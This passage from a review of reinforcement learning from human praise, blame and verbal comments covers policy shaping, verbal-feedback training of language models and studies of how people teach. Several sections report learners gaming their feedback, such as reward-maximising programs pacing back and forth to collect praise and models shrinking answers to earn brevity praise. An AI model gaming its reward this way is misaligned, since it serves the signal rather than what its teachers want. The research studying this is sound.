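Counting remarks works only if the agent returns to the same state. A robot arm with continuously varying joint angles will almost never be in exactly the same state twice. In each new state, D is 0 for every action, so the formula returns 0.5 for all of them and the agent behaves as if it had no teacher. Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017) point out in *Explore, Exploit or Listen* that camera images cause the same problem, because the agent can't match a new view to one particular earlier state. Feedback can also be sparser than in the 2013 experiments, where the teacher commented on at least 10% of actions. The Mario volunteers commented on 1.5%.

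Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, replace the counts with a neural network, so that a remark also affects similar states. For each action, the network outputs y, the probability that the action is good in the current state. Training adjusts the network to make the teacher's remarks more probable, where the probability of hearing "right" is

y C + (1 − y)(1 − C)

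With C = 0.7, the predicted probability of praise stays between 0.3 and 0.7. Even when the network rates an action as certainly good, it still predicts a 30% chance of "wrong" as feedback, so one contrary remark has a limited effect.

They tested this method, Deep Policy Shaping, on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach a target. The teacher was again a program and stopped commenting after 10,000 steps. Wei and colleagues compared the method with DQN-TAMER, the system of Arakawa and colleagues, and with a deep Q-learner that received no feedback. They averaged over 100 random settings, since someone training a real robot couldn't afford to tune them. The table shows the change in accumulated reward relative to the learner without feedback:

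| Correct remarks | Deep Policy Shaping | DQN-TAMER |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +16% | +5% |
| 75% | +4% | +1% |
| 60% | −2% | −6% |

Only the +16% and −6% differences from the learner without feedback were statistically significant. Deep Policy Shaping also had the true C, which DQN-TAMER cannot use. Because the network can still learn the teacher's mistakes, Wei and colleagues gradually push its outputs towards 0.5. This reintroduces a hand-chosen fading schedule, which Advise did not need.

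If the actions are continuous too, such as the exact force on a joint, there is no list of actions to label. Sheidlower, Short and Moore (2022), in *Environment Guided Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, train one policy on the teacher's remarks and another on the task reward, then take a weighted average of their actions. A cap on the teacher's weight plays a role similar to C. With a simple program as the teacher, a simulated robot learned to push a ball to a goal with 50% success in about 25 minutes, well ahead of the standard algorithms. On a walking task, the method made large early gains, but some standard algorithms later overtook it. Sheidlower and colleagues suspect that the agent had nothing more to learn from the teacher, which praised almost any forward movement. Averaging actions also carries a risk that multiplying probabilities doesn't, because if one policy would pass an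 obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the average action steers the robot toward the obstacle.

Another way to cover new states is to use the teacher's words. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2018) combined policy shaping with language and improved learning in versions of Frogger the agent hadn't seen.

### Actions that are neither right nor wrong

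Advise also requires every action to be either good or bad. The slow step right in cell 1 is worth 5.2, compared with 6.2 for the normal step and 4.58 for walking into the wall. Teachers could reasonably call the slow step "right" because it makes progress or "wrong" because a better move exists, but Advise has to treat one of these labels as a mistake. It also gives "wrong" the same weight whether the agent wasted a step or jumped in front of a car, so the agent has to learn the difference from the task reward.

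When the NeurIPS reviewers raised the possibility that several actions could be good, Griffith and colleagues replied that even the version that assumes one good action would eventually favor all the good actions over the bad ones, only more slowly. Real teachers seem to accept alternatives. In the study by Cederborg and colleagues, labels from 26 people helped the agent more than labels from a program that recognized only one winning strategy.

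A teacher whose standards rise during training causes more trouble. One reviewer gave the example of a trainer who teaches a rat to pull a chain by rewarding it first for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues answered that the early labels guide exploration and that the agent's own learning takes over once the feedback stops. But the labels don't expire, so if the trainer has said "right" ten times when the rat touched the chain, it takes ten "wrong" remarks to bring the count back to 0.

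Whether experience can outweigh outdated remarks depends on the underlying learner. A Bayesian Q-learner can become almost certain of the best action, so a few outdated remarks hardly matter by then. An agent that chooses at a fixed temperature never becomes that certain. With Q-values of 6.2 and 4.58 and τ = 1.5, its own policy moves right in cell 1 about 75% of the time. In the version that allows several good actions, two outdated "wrong" remarks about that move at C = 0.7 reduce this to 48%, where it stays until someone corrects the remarks.

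## Feedback as language: learning from what the comment says

Almost every method so far would treat "no, this is wrong, you dropped a minus sign" exactly like "wrong". Suppose a language model has to solve 3 − (x − 2) = 1. In one attempt, it removes the brackets incorrectly, gets 3 − x − 2 = 1, and answers x = 0. In another, it correctly gets to 5 − x = 1 but then answers x = 6. Both attempts receive the same reward of −1, although they need different corrections. The comment about the minus sign locates the mistake in the first attempt and nearly corrects it. The last of the five views holds that the learner should use this information.

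In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe three problems with turning comments into numbers. First, the number loses information. An answer that is correct but repetitive and one that is compact but full of typos might both get 0.8. Second, some comments, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", have no obvious score. Third, praise is easier to earn on a simple maths problem than on a hard programming task, so scores from different tasks aren't comparable.

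The corridor agent couldn't use an explanation because it had no way to connect words with moves. A language model has already learned from text what dropping a minus sign means. It also fits the earlier definition of a policy. The state is the problem it is given, the action is its written answer, and the model assigns a probability to every possible answer.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys this area and distinguishes comments that improve one answer from comments that change the model. If a user points out that step 3 should divide by 2, not 4, the model can fix that answer and still make the same mistake tomorrow. The methods below use comments in training, so the model does better later without help. The survey orders these methods by how much they compress the comment, from keeping the full text to keeping only a number.

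### Asking for the kind of answer that earns praise

Luo and colleagues keep the full text. Their method, the feedback-conditional policy or FCP, trains a model to produce the answer that a given comment was about:

1. The model answers many problems, and a commenter writes a comment on each answer.
2. The program puts the comment in front of the problem and trains the model to make the answer that received this comment more probable. It does this for good and bad answers alike.
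3. To use the trained model, someone puts a favorable comment, such as "correct and clear", in front of a new problem. The model then writes the kind of answer that tends to receive that comment.

Training maximises the average of log π(o | x, c), where x is the problem, o the answer and c the comment. With enough data, the best solution follows Bayes' rule:

π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) × P(c | x, o)

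Here π_ref is the original model, and P(c | x, o) is the probability that the commenter would respond to answer o with comment c.

In the corridor, an agent in cell 1 goes left or right with equal probability, and the person says "good" after 80% of moves right and 20% of moves left. Given the comment "good", the agent should go right with probability 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. Policy shaping gave the same answer, but in FCP the comment c can be any sentence.

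Purely favorable comments may be rare in the training data. The model might have been trained only on comments like "correct but long-winded" and "concise but wrong", and would have to combine them to produce an answer that is both correct and concise. Luo and colleagues compare this to an image generator that was trained on pictures of bananas and of surfers and can draw a surfing banana. Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that this works, since training determines the model's behaviour only for comments that occur in the data. For other comments, its behaviour depends on what it has already learned about language.

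In a second stage, the model answers problems preceded by a favorable comment, and the commenter writes a new comment on each answer. The model then trains on the answer with the new comment. If the favorable comment was "correct and clear" but the model made a sign error, the answer becomes an example of a sign error.

In the ideal case, every round multiplies the odds by the same factor. The corridor agent's probability of going right, given "good", rises from 0.8 to 0.94 and then to 0.98. Advise computes the same values after one, two and three "right" remarks with C = 0.8. FCP is therefore as vulnerable as Advise to a commenter who keeps making the same mistake.

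Luo and colleagues tested FCP on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 251,000 maths problems. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the comments and scored each answer. They compared FCP with a method that trained only on correct answers and with GRPO, a standard algorithm that makes an answer more probable if it scores above the average of several answers to the same problem. GRPO used GPT-5-nano's scores.

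| Training | Average accuracy on five maths tests |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Correct answers only | 30.4% |
| FCP, first stage | 28.8% |
| GRPO | 38.4% |
| Correct answers only, then GRPO | 37.1% |
| FCP, both stages | 38.7% |

FCP and GRPO were practically tied, and FCP also roughly matched the best competing method on tests of general reasoning (47.8% against 47.5%). So the comments worked as well as the scores, but their extra information didn't make the model noticeably more accurate.

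The model learned what the comments mean. On one of the maths tests, the trained model got 68.5% right with a fully positive comment in front of the problem and 17.1% with a fully negative one. The untrained model got 63.8%. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of the answers contained code, compared with 22.7% when the comment was fully positive.

Taking comments literally also made training unstable. When the favorable comments included praise for being concise, the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for brevity and trained on those answers, so its answers kept shrinking. Leaving out comments about length fixed this.

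Only FCP's update works without answer checkers, scores or data filtering, though Luo and colleagues describe FCP as a whole that way. To prepare the first stage, they generated eight answers per problem, dropped the problems where all eight were right or all were wrong, and picked one right and one wrong answer for each remaining problem. They also used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as favorable.

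The direction of prediction mattered a great deal. An existing method does the reverse of FCP, training the model to write the comment after seeing the answer. With the same brief comments, the existing method reduced accuracy to 9.1%, far below the untrained model's.

### Rewarding revisions that a checker confirms

The second family keeps the numerical reward and uses comments to create better attempts for it to judge. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, start from a weakness of GRPO. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO calculates an advantage for each answer:

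A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation

With two correct answers out of eight, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. As in COACH, the zero point depends on the learner's current performance. But if all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing. This happens 66% of the time on a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, so under GRPO the model learns little from the problems where it most needs to improve.

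MulFeRL uses comments only in this situation:

1. The model answers a problem eight times. If the checker finds both right and wrong answers, the program makes an ordinary GRPO update. If all eight are right, it moves on.
2. If all eight are wrong, a commenter reads them and writes one comment, which names the main mistake and suggests steps to fix it but must not reveal the final answer.
3. The program inserts the comment at the start of the model's reasoning, and the model tries eight more times.
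4. If some of the new answers are right, the program makes a GRPO update on the new group. If all are right, it uses a separate formula to compare them with the earlier failures. If all are still wrong, the model gets one more comment and eight more tries, after which the program abandons the problem without an update.

If a comment raises the success rate from 5% to 30%, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts rises from 34% to 94%. A useless comment usually leads to eight more failures, which don't change the model.

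The separate formula in step 4 is necessary because eight successes have no contrast either. For each answer y, let s(y) measure how much more probable the answer is now than under a fixed reference copy of the model, on a logarithmic scale and averaged over the length of the answer. The program pairs each success y⁺ with a failure y⁻ from the previous round and minimises

−log σ( τ [ s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) − m ] )

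where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, τ sets how sharply the formula responds to differences, and m is an optional margin, which can be 0. The loss falls as the successes become more probable relative to the failures.

Li and colleagues trained two models on 4,000 maths problems, with comments written by GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model. They tested the trained models without comments on eight benchmarks in maths, science and general reasoning. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B was 30.2% before training, 39.6% after GRPO and 46.3% after MulFeRL. For a newer model with 4 billion parameters, the three scores were 50.3%, 61.2% and 68.4%. Without the separate formula for groups where every revision succeeded, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 42.5%.

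Part of this gain may come from access to GPT-4o. To test this, Li and colleagues spent about the same amount of money training the models to imitate GPT-4o's output. The two models reached 44.1% and 66.2%, so imitation alone produced most of the improvement over GRPO, and comments added about two points.

There is better evidence that the comments help from runs in which an untrained copy of the 4-billion-parameter model wrote them, because no stronger model was involved. The trained model reached 65.6%, 4.4 points above GRPO. But the comments have to be reasonably good. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote them, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 61.3%, no better than with GRPO.

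### Learning to give the revised answer unprompted

MulFeRL keeps the comment in the input when it trains on a revised answer, so the improvement has to carry over to problems that come without a comment. Two later methods instead train the model to produce the revised answer from the original prompt alone.

*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to behave like a person, for example by haggling over a price or making a student's typical mistakes. A judge, usually GPT-5-nano, gives each first attempt a score and a comment, and the model uses the comment to write a revised attempt. The method, DITTO, puts first and revised attempts into one GRPO group and calculates the probabilities of both as if the model had seen only the original prompt.

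If eight first attempts score 0 and their eight revisions score 1, the average is 0.5, so each revision gets an advantage of +1 and each first attempt −1. DITTO doesn't need MulFeRL's separate formula for this case because the group already contains both high and low scores. DITTO also makes a second GRPO update on the revised attempts alone, to improve the model's use of comments. Without this update, the revisions' lead over the first attempts grew early in training but later shrank.

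On ten tasks, the average score was 0.533 before training, 0.678 with GRPO and 0.726 with DITTO. The model improved even though it already outscored its judge, GPT-5-nano, which averaged 0.469. The results for individual tasks are less certain, because Sun and colleagues typically tested only 100 examples for each. They find that comments help most on subjective tasks, and the largest gain over GRPO was in imitating a particular person's style. However, the gain was almost as large on a test about characters' false beliefs, which has definite answers.

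The negotiation task shows what a single score can leave out. The judge rated several aspects of each conversation, including whether the model kept its secrets, but the reward didn't directly target secrecy. Under GRPO, the model became worse at keeping secrets during training. DITTO preserved this ability better, presumably because a comment can point out a leak even if the total score hardly changes.

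*More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to product recommendations. In one example, the model recommends *Twilight* to a reader of *The Hobbit* and *Harry Potter*. A simulated user rates it 2 out of 5 and asks for less romance and more adventure, and the model switches to *The Lightning Thief*. The main reward depends on whether the recommendation matches the item the real customer chose next.

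A model can be very unlikely to produce the revised recommendations from the original prompt, which makes them hard to learn. If training maximised each token's probability p times its advantage, a token (a small piece of the output) with a probability of 0.5 would get 50 times as much weight in the update as one with a probability of 0.01. Chen and colleagues replace p with p / (p + 0.1), which reduces this ratio to about 1.7.

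For phone accessories, the customer's next item was among the top ten recommendations 5.3% of the time, compared with 4.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting model. Training took 1.47 times as long.

### Can a model learn from the comment itself?

Li and colleagues write that verbal feedback is "not an optimizable learning signal" and should not be optimised directly. Luo and colleagues call it "a first-class training signal" and train on it without a reward.

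Li and colleagues are right that a sentence has no size, so an algorithm can't maximise it. But FCP doesn't try to. The comment is part of the input, and the quantity that training maximises is the probability of the answer. Luo and colleagues also prove that the ideal policy for a favorable comment c⁺ is the one that maximises

E[log P(c⁺ | x, o)] − KL(π, π_ref)

The first term is the average log-probability that the commenter would write c⁺. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy π moves away from the original model. "Correct and clear" therefore does have a numerical reward, which depends on how likely the commenter is to write it. The programmer no longer has to choose the reward's size, but training still pushes the model toward answers that earn praise. Late in training, GPT-5-nano gave FCP's answers lower scores than GRPO's although the two were equally accurate, so this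 push may be weaker than it is when a model is trained on scores.

The more important difference is the effect of a wrong comment. If the commenter calls a faulty proof "correct and clear", FCP learns that faulty proofs of this kind earn that comment. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained on full comments may learn to follow even incorrect ones. In MulFeRL, a false comment can mislead the model, but it can't make the checker accept a wrong answer.

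That protection applies only during training. When Li and colleagues gave the trained 7-billion-parameter model one comment and a second try at test time, accurate comments raised its score from 46.3% to 51.7%, while comments written to support the wrong verdict lowered it to 43.8%.

MulFeRL's protection limits it to tasks with checkable answers, and it learns only what affects the checker's result. A comment such as "Correct, but hard to follow" would not affect the reward. The commenter also never sees a problem that the model solves even once in eight tries, although the failed tries might contain instructive mistakes. FCP can use both kinds of comment, and its users can later ask in words for clarity. DITTO doesn't need a checker either, but it relies on the same judge for the comment and the score, so one misjudgement can corrupt both.

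### When the comment is only "wrong"

If comments contain only accurate verdicts, FCP's formula loses its advantage over simply training on correct answers. P("right" | x, o) is then 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every wrong one, so asking for "right" restricts the original model to its correct answers. The simpler method has the same target, and in the maths experiment it did slightly better than FCP's first stage, with 30.4% against 28.8%.

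Luo and colleagues also tested less expert comments, such as "That looks right to me, concise and easy to follow." With the same training settings, these gave 32.8% accuracy, compared with 35.3% for comments in the style of a professional reviewer. But even the casual comments include reasons, so this doesn't show how FCP would do with verdicts without reasons.

Li and colleagues tested bare verdicts directly. They trained models with MulFeRL on either verdicts or full comments and gave them one comment of the same kind at test time, followed by a second try. The GRPO models in the table saw no comments in training but received the same help at test time:

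| Model | Comment | GRPO | MulFeRL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Verdict only | 41.44% | 43.05% | 1.61 |
| | Full comment | 43.83% | 51.72% | 7.89 |
| 4 billion parameters | Verdict only | 62.68% | 64.38% | 1.70 |
| | Full comment | 64.76% | 72.05% | 7.29 |

Most of MulFeRL's advantage disappears when the comments leave out the diagnosis. This makes sense because the method collects a comment only when all eight answers have failed, so a comment of just "wrong" adds little information.

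The recommendation experiments support the same conclusion. When the simulated user said only "I like it" or "I do not like it", the recommender did about as well as with no comments. Detailed comments meant for a different customer made it do worse than it did with no comments, so the details have to fit the customer.

### Who wrote the comments

Models wrote the comments in all four experiments. GPT-5-nano wrote even Luo and colleagues' "real-world user" comments, in the same response as the expert review and the score, so they probably reflect the same assessment in looser words. The 2.5-point loss measures the effect of vaguer language, but not the effect of mistakes that real users would make and GPT-5-nano doesn't.

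The comments in MulFeRL are further from everyday speech. The commenter has instructions to find the earliest mistake, quote the line where it occurs, explain the errors step by step and list the repairs, which few people would do after saying "no, this is wrong."

Chen and colleagues come closest to using human opinions. Their simulated user is a language model given summaries of a customer's past Amazon reviews and of other people's reviews of the item. Its predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.6 to 0.8 stars, depending on the product category. They leave comments from real users to future work.

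Replacing the models with people would also require a lot of reading. The Mario volunteers only had to press a key, but to write one comment for MulFeRL, a person would have to read eight failed solutions, each up to about 8,000 tokens long, and work out what went wrong in them.

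## Do people use praise and blame as rewards or as messages?

Each of the five views assumes something about what people mean, which researchers can test by watching people teach. The reward view, which treats "good" as a reward that the learner should try to earn again, is the easiest to isolate. The other four treat the word as a message about the action, the learner or the task.

The two ideas predict different behaviour from teachers when a learner could profit from repeating a praised step, as the pacing agent did in the corridor. A teacher who thinks of praise as a reward should make sure that the learner gets the most reward by finishing the task. If the learner still finds a profitable loop, this teacher should cut the praise for the early steps or punish the learner for going back. A teacher who thinks of praise as a message will mark each move as right or wrong and leave the learner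 to work out the rest. This feedback will often contain profitable loops, which the teacher has no reason to remove.

Some tasks cannot show whether people use praise as a reward or as a message. If the learner makes only one choice or has a discount factor of 0, praising the right option works in either case.

### What a learner can infer from a message

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that people should treat a teacher's praise differently from other pleasant experiences. They distinguish reward feedback, which the learner tries to maximise, from value feedback, which indicates how good an action is, counting its consequences.

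In one of their examples, a mother scolds a toddler for climbing onto a chair next to the kitchen counter, where a knife is lying. If the toddler treats the scolding only as an unpleasant experience, the toddler learns to avoid the chair. If the toddler takes it as a value judgement, the toddler can infer that the mother probably objects to the whole plan of using the chair to reach the counter and the shiny knife. Praise for one action can likewise imply that the alternatives are no better, which wouldn't follow if the praise were just a reward.

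Teaching with rewards is also more work, because the teacher has to punish every route back to a praised step, and larger tasks have more of these routes.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, turned the message hypothesis into a learning algorithm. The learner considers every policy π* that the teacher might have in mind and updates its probability with Bayes' rule:

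P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Here h is the training history so far, and each factor is the probability that a teacher who wanted π* would respond to action a in state s with remark f. The corridor has three cells with two possible moves in each, so there are eight possible policies. If the teacher is always correct, one "good" for moving right in cell 1 rules out four of them. One "good" for moving right in each cell leaves only the policy of always going right. The learner gains nothing by going back to hear the same praise again.

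This resembles Advise, but the probabilities apply to whole policies instead of single actions. That lets the programmer build in assumptions about which policies are plausible, although a wrong assumption can slow learning.

### Training a dog to avoid the garden

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reported the first experiments. Participants trained virtual dogs on a 3 × 3 grid of tiles. The dog had to walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, staying off the four garden tiles. After each step, the participant set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to treats (1).

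In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs make one move each, which covered every possible move. The experimenters could then calculate what each person's feedback would teach a dog that maximised reward. They looked at a loop that goes up, up and right along the path, then down through two garden tiles and left to the start. For 36 of the 39 people, the feedback on these six steps added up to more than 0, with an average of +1.20, so a dog that cared enough about future rewards would gain by repeating the loop.

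Participants seemed to understand that a dog would accept some scolding in return for more praise. In the 2019 paper, 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all.

In the 2015 analysis, the feedback fell into two main patterns. Seventeen people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, as the message hypothesis predicted. Another 17 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even if it led away from the house, which neither hypothesis had predicted. Only one person's feedback looked like a system of incentives.

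A shock seems more like a punishment and "Bad dog!" more like a message, so the mixed scale might have affected the result. Ho and colleagues checked this in 2019 with 80 new participants. Half could give only physical responses (shock, tap, rub and biscuit), and half could give only scolding and praise. In the physical group, 36 of 40 people produced a profitable loop, as did 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

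Teachers might still remove such loops as a dog improves. To find out, the researchers had people train a single dog over several "days". The dog's behaviour followed a script in which it improved, did the task perfectly for a while and then walked the six-step loop:

| Training | People | Average total for the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Separate dogs, one move each | 39 | +1.20 |
| One dog, after 2 perfect days | 37 | +0.67 |
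| One dog, after 7 perfect days | 41 | +0.19 |

After two perfect days, 24 of the 37 people still gave the loop a net positive reward. After seven perfect days, the average net reward no longer differed significantly from 0. Praise for correct steps along the path shrank steadily, but on the day of the loop in the longer experiment it was still about 0.43, close to an ordinary "Good dog!"

This decline fits the reward view better than the rest of the data does, since a trainer who rewards good behaviour might gradually wean the dog off treats. But the trainer could end the loop at once by scolding the dog harder for entering the garden. The simplest version of the message hypothesis doesn't predict the decline either, as acknowledged in the 2015 paper. However, a teacher who compares each step with the dog's usual behaviour would praise good steps less as they became routine.

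### When the learner exploits the praise

The scripted dogs couldn't respond to feedback. In three further experiments with 180 people each, Ho and colleagues used programs that learned from it. Each participant taught one of six programs for ten days of up to ten steps each. Four of the programs maximised reward, and two used the Bayesian method to infer what the teacher wanted. Ho and colleagues promised participants a bonus that depended on how well the learner later performed alone.

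Participants taught all six programs to stay on the path, but only the two Bayesian learners reliably went on to enter the house. The reward maximisers walked back and forth to collect more praise. All six programs learned the task from a simulated teacher that punished steps backwards or into the garden and gave a large reward at the house, so the task was not too hard for the reward maximisers.

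The human teachers didn't change their approach when the learner exploited it. They didn't cut praise for the early steps more for reward maximisers than for Bayesian learners in any of the three experiments. In the first, they even gave slightly more praise to the reward maximisers that planned ahead, which were best able to exploit it. The main result was the same when the second experiment removed the dogs' random moves, which might have hidden what the dogs had learned, and when the third replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy.

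### A message or a badly designed incentive?

These experiments provide strong evidence that people's feedback is unsuitable for a learner that maximises it. They provide weaker evidence about what people intend, because the researchers infer intention from the pattern of feedback. Someone could intend praise as a reward and fail to foresee the loop. *Social is special* itself argues that designing rewards without loops is difficult, which makes this explanation more plausible.

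Two findings count against the idea that people meant their remarks as rewards but were confused. Participants followed the scripted dog's progress closely. In the first of the two experiments, their ratings of its ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with the true values. Those who taught the reward maximisers also had up to ten days to notice the problem and expected to earn more by solving it. If they had been confused, they would probably have tried something else, though they might not have known what to try. Under either explanation, designing a learner to maximise the raw remarks fails.

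The setting was also narrow. The grid had nine tiles, and people responded with a slider or five buttons after every step, so they couldn't explain themselves or skip a response. They knew the dogs and the boy were not real. None of the learners was described as a robot or a computer program, and people might expect a machine to take praise more literally. The results also don't distinguish among the other four views, because a loop that yields net positive reward can arise whether "good" refers to an action's value, an improvement or the right move.

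### Praise that fades once the learner has learned

Loops that earn the agent net reward are more likely when trainers give more praise than blame, as almost all the TAMER trainers did. The first dog experiment suggests this isn't a fixed habit. When people had to judge every possible move, including the wrong ones, their average response was nearly neutral (−0.03). So trainers may give more praise partly because learners soon start to behave well. That can't be the whole explanation, since some TAMER trainers gave mostly praise even to agents that played badly.

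The best evidence that feedback fades outside the laboratory comes from *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001). Cobot was a program that ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where people met to chat. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two people, bringing up a topic or staying silent. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it. Friendly or hostile gestures, such as a hug or a spank, counted as weaker feedback. Cobot learned from both kinds of feedback with a standard reinforcement learning method and kept a separate policy for each user.

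Over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people, so about 5% of its actions got any response. Most users soon lost interest, and 218 of them gave feedback 20 times or fewer. One user, User M, gave it 594 times. She liked "roll calls", a word game in which people echo a phrase they agree with, and Cobot learned to choose them for her with probability 0.99.

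The average reward fell during the experiment, which would normally mean that learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues explain that satisfied users saw no need to keep saying so. User M and another devoted trainer gave less feedback of both kinds as Cobot's behaviour came to match their wishes. We would expect this if they meant their feedback as a message, since they could stop once it was understood, whereas someone rewarding good behaviour would have to continue. But users also got bored, and novelty was highly valued in LambdaMOO, so fading interest could explain some of the decline. The paper doesn't report how the feedback divided between praise and blame, so we can't tell whether Cobot's users favoured praise.

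*Social is special* cites Cobot among the disappointing attempts to train reward learners and warns that such learners lose what they have learned when the feedback stops. Yet Isbell and colleagues report that Cobot successfully learned the preferences of the users who had clear ones. It probably succeeded partly because it had little opportunity to exploit a loop. User M wanted roll calls in almost any situation, so Cobot's task was close to a single repeated choice, where rewards and messages have the same effect. Its success is therefore weak evidence about tasks with several steps, such as reaching a goal.

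### Rewards for actions still to come

Other trainers used the reward signal to guide the learner's next actions, which it can't express. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had people teach a simulated robot in real time to test whether the rewards people give are compatible with the ones a reinforcement learner expects. In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) report that people used the signal for guidance as well as to judge the robot's past actions.

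A reward learner will wrongly credit such guidance to its last action. Suppose the corridor agent has just moved left into the wall in cell 1, and the person presses "good" to encourage a move to the right. If "good" is worth 10, the learning rate is 0.5 and all entries start at 0, the Q-value of left rises to 0.5 × (−1 + 10) = 4.5, while right stays at 0. The agent therefore walks into the wall again, and more encouragement raises the value of left further.

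Such a button press is hard to describe as a reward, because the person makes it before the robot has done anything to deserve one. This finding is therefore more direct evidence that people use feedback as messages than the loops that give the agent net positive reward, which could be mistakes. It also creates a problem for TAMER and Advise, which both treat feedback as information about an action the agent has already taken.

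Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) responded by changing the learner. They gave people separate channels for guidance and feedback, made the robot's behaviour easier to interpret and had it respond to its errors. In a second user study, the version with guidance learned significantly better on several measures. We can't tell from this improvement how much clearer the remaining feedback became, because guidance also helps the robot choose its next action. They later found that people were less likely to use the feedback channel for encouragement when they had a separate button for it. This suggests that people sort their messages when the interface allows it.

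### Can the reward view adapt?

A defender of the reward view can reply that nobody told these teachers how the learner worked. The simulated teacher's strategy of saving the big reward for the goal and punishing every step back is simple enough to explain. The dog experiments didn't test whether people could follow this strategy if told about it, but they do show that most people don't discover it by watching the learner. Understanding the theory may not be enough either, because Ho and colleagues point out that people who know reinforcement learning also accidentally create loops that give the learner a net reward. In larger tasks, the learner would have more ways to go back, and the teacher would have to punish them all.

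A programmer could instead let people teach naturally and change the numbers afterwards, for example by making each "wrong" count for more than each "good". This could make the six-step loop unrewarding, because most people punish the wrong moves in it. It wouldn't help when people praise the learner for walking in both directions along the path, because that loop contains no blame to magnify. In the experiment with separate physical and verbal scales, 55 of the 80 participants did this for at least one pair of neighbouring tiles.

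Shrinking the rewards assigned to all remarks can help only if the agent also receives a task reward, as in the corridor. The dogs received no task reward, so the experiments are a harsher test of the reward view than one using a robot that adds praise to a well-designed task reward.

The programmer can also lower the discount factor, which Knox and Stone's results support for tasks that end at a goal. But at a discount factor of 0, the learner works like TAMER and no longer maximizes total praise over time, so it hardly treats praise as a reward.

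## What number should a remark get?

Even if people mean their remarks as messages, most of the algorithms so far need a number for each one. The programmer has to decide whether the remark is positive or negative, how large it is and how much weight it gets relative to any other reward. The Spanish-speaking robot's word table fixed the sign and size of five words. But people use many more words, and the same word can be praise in one tone of voice and blame in another.

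### Praise or blame?

Kim and Scassellati (2007), in *Learning to refine behavior using prosodic feedback*, classified a tutor's remarks using only prosody, which is the melody, loudness and rhythm of speech. Nico, a humanoid robot, had to learn which of nine waves the tutor preferred. The waves differed in how far and how fast the elbow swung. After each wave the tutor spoke, and the program measured 15 features of the voice. It then found the three closest matches among labelled recordings of the same tutor and took their majority label, approval or disapproval. Nico learned the preferred wave from these labels by Q-learning. The demonstration doesn't show that the method would work with a stranger, because the only speaker was the tutor whose voice had trained the classifier.

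*Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) reports two exploratory studies in which tone carried information about the task, and suggests using tone alongside explicit feedback.

Other systems take the sign from the words. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Table Balancing Robot*, Jeon, Kim and Kang (2021) trained a small humanoid robot to keep a table level while a person lifted the other side. A speech recogniser turned the person's speech into text, and a sentiment program scored how positive the text was, from −1 to 1. "Well done" became 0.8, "Fine" 0.6, "Try again" −0.5 and "That is not how you do it" about −0.7. On a set of 100 phrases, the speech recogniser was right 86% of the time and the sentiment program 96%. If the recogniser can't make out a remark, the robot treats it as silence. The robot then learns nothing from the remark, but this does less harm than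 a wrong sign, which teaches it the opposite of what the person meant.

The sentiment score measures how positive a phrase sounds, but a phrase can sound positive while criticising the learner. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Top left would have been better", which scores +17 on the paper's scale. A program that assigned this score to the learner's last move would reward a mistake.

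Timing can also change what a comment refers to, as with the encouragement Thomaz and Breazeal's trainers gave in advance. *How people talk when teaching a robot* (2008) distinguishes speech before an action, while the learner is showing what it intends to do, and afterward.

### Working out what the praise was for

Sumers and colleagues paired 208 people, one teacher and one learner per pair, for a game in which the learner steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes. Each shape was worth between −10 and 10 points, but only the teacher could see the values. The learner had 8 seconds to collect shapes, and then the teacher sent a message saying whatever they liked. Each pair played ten rounds, which produced 1,040 messages in total.

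The method turns each message into a sentiment score and a target. The target depends on the kind of message:

- "Good job" evaluates what the learner just did, so the target is the set of objects it collected.
- "Top left would have been better" names another option, so the target is the objects in the top left corner.
- "I think Yellow is bad" describes the task, so the target is the colour yellow.

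About 63% of the rounds contained evaluations, 34% descriptions and 6% alternatives, and some contained more than one kind. Teachers mostly gave descriptions at first and moved to evaluations as the learner improved.

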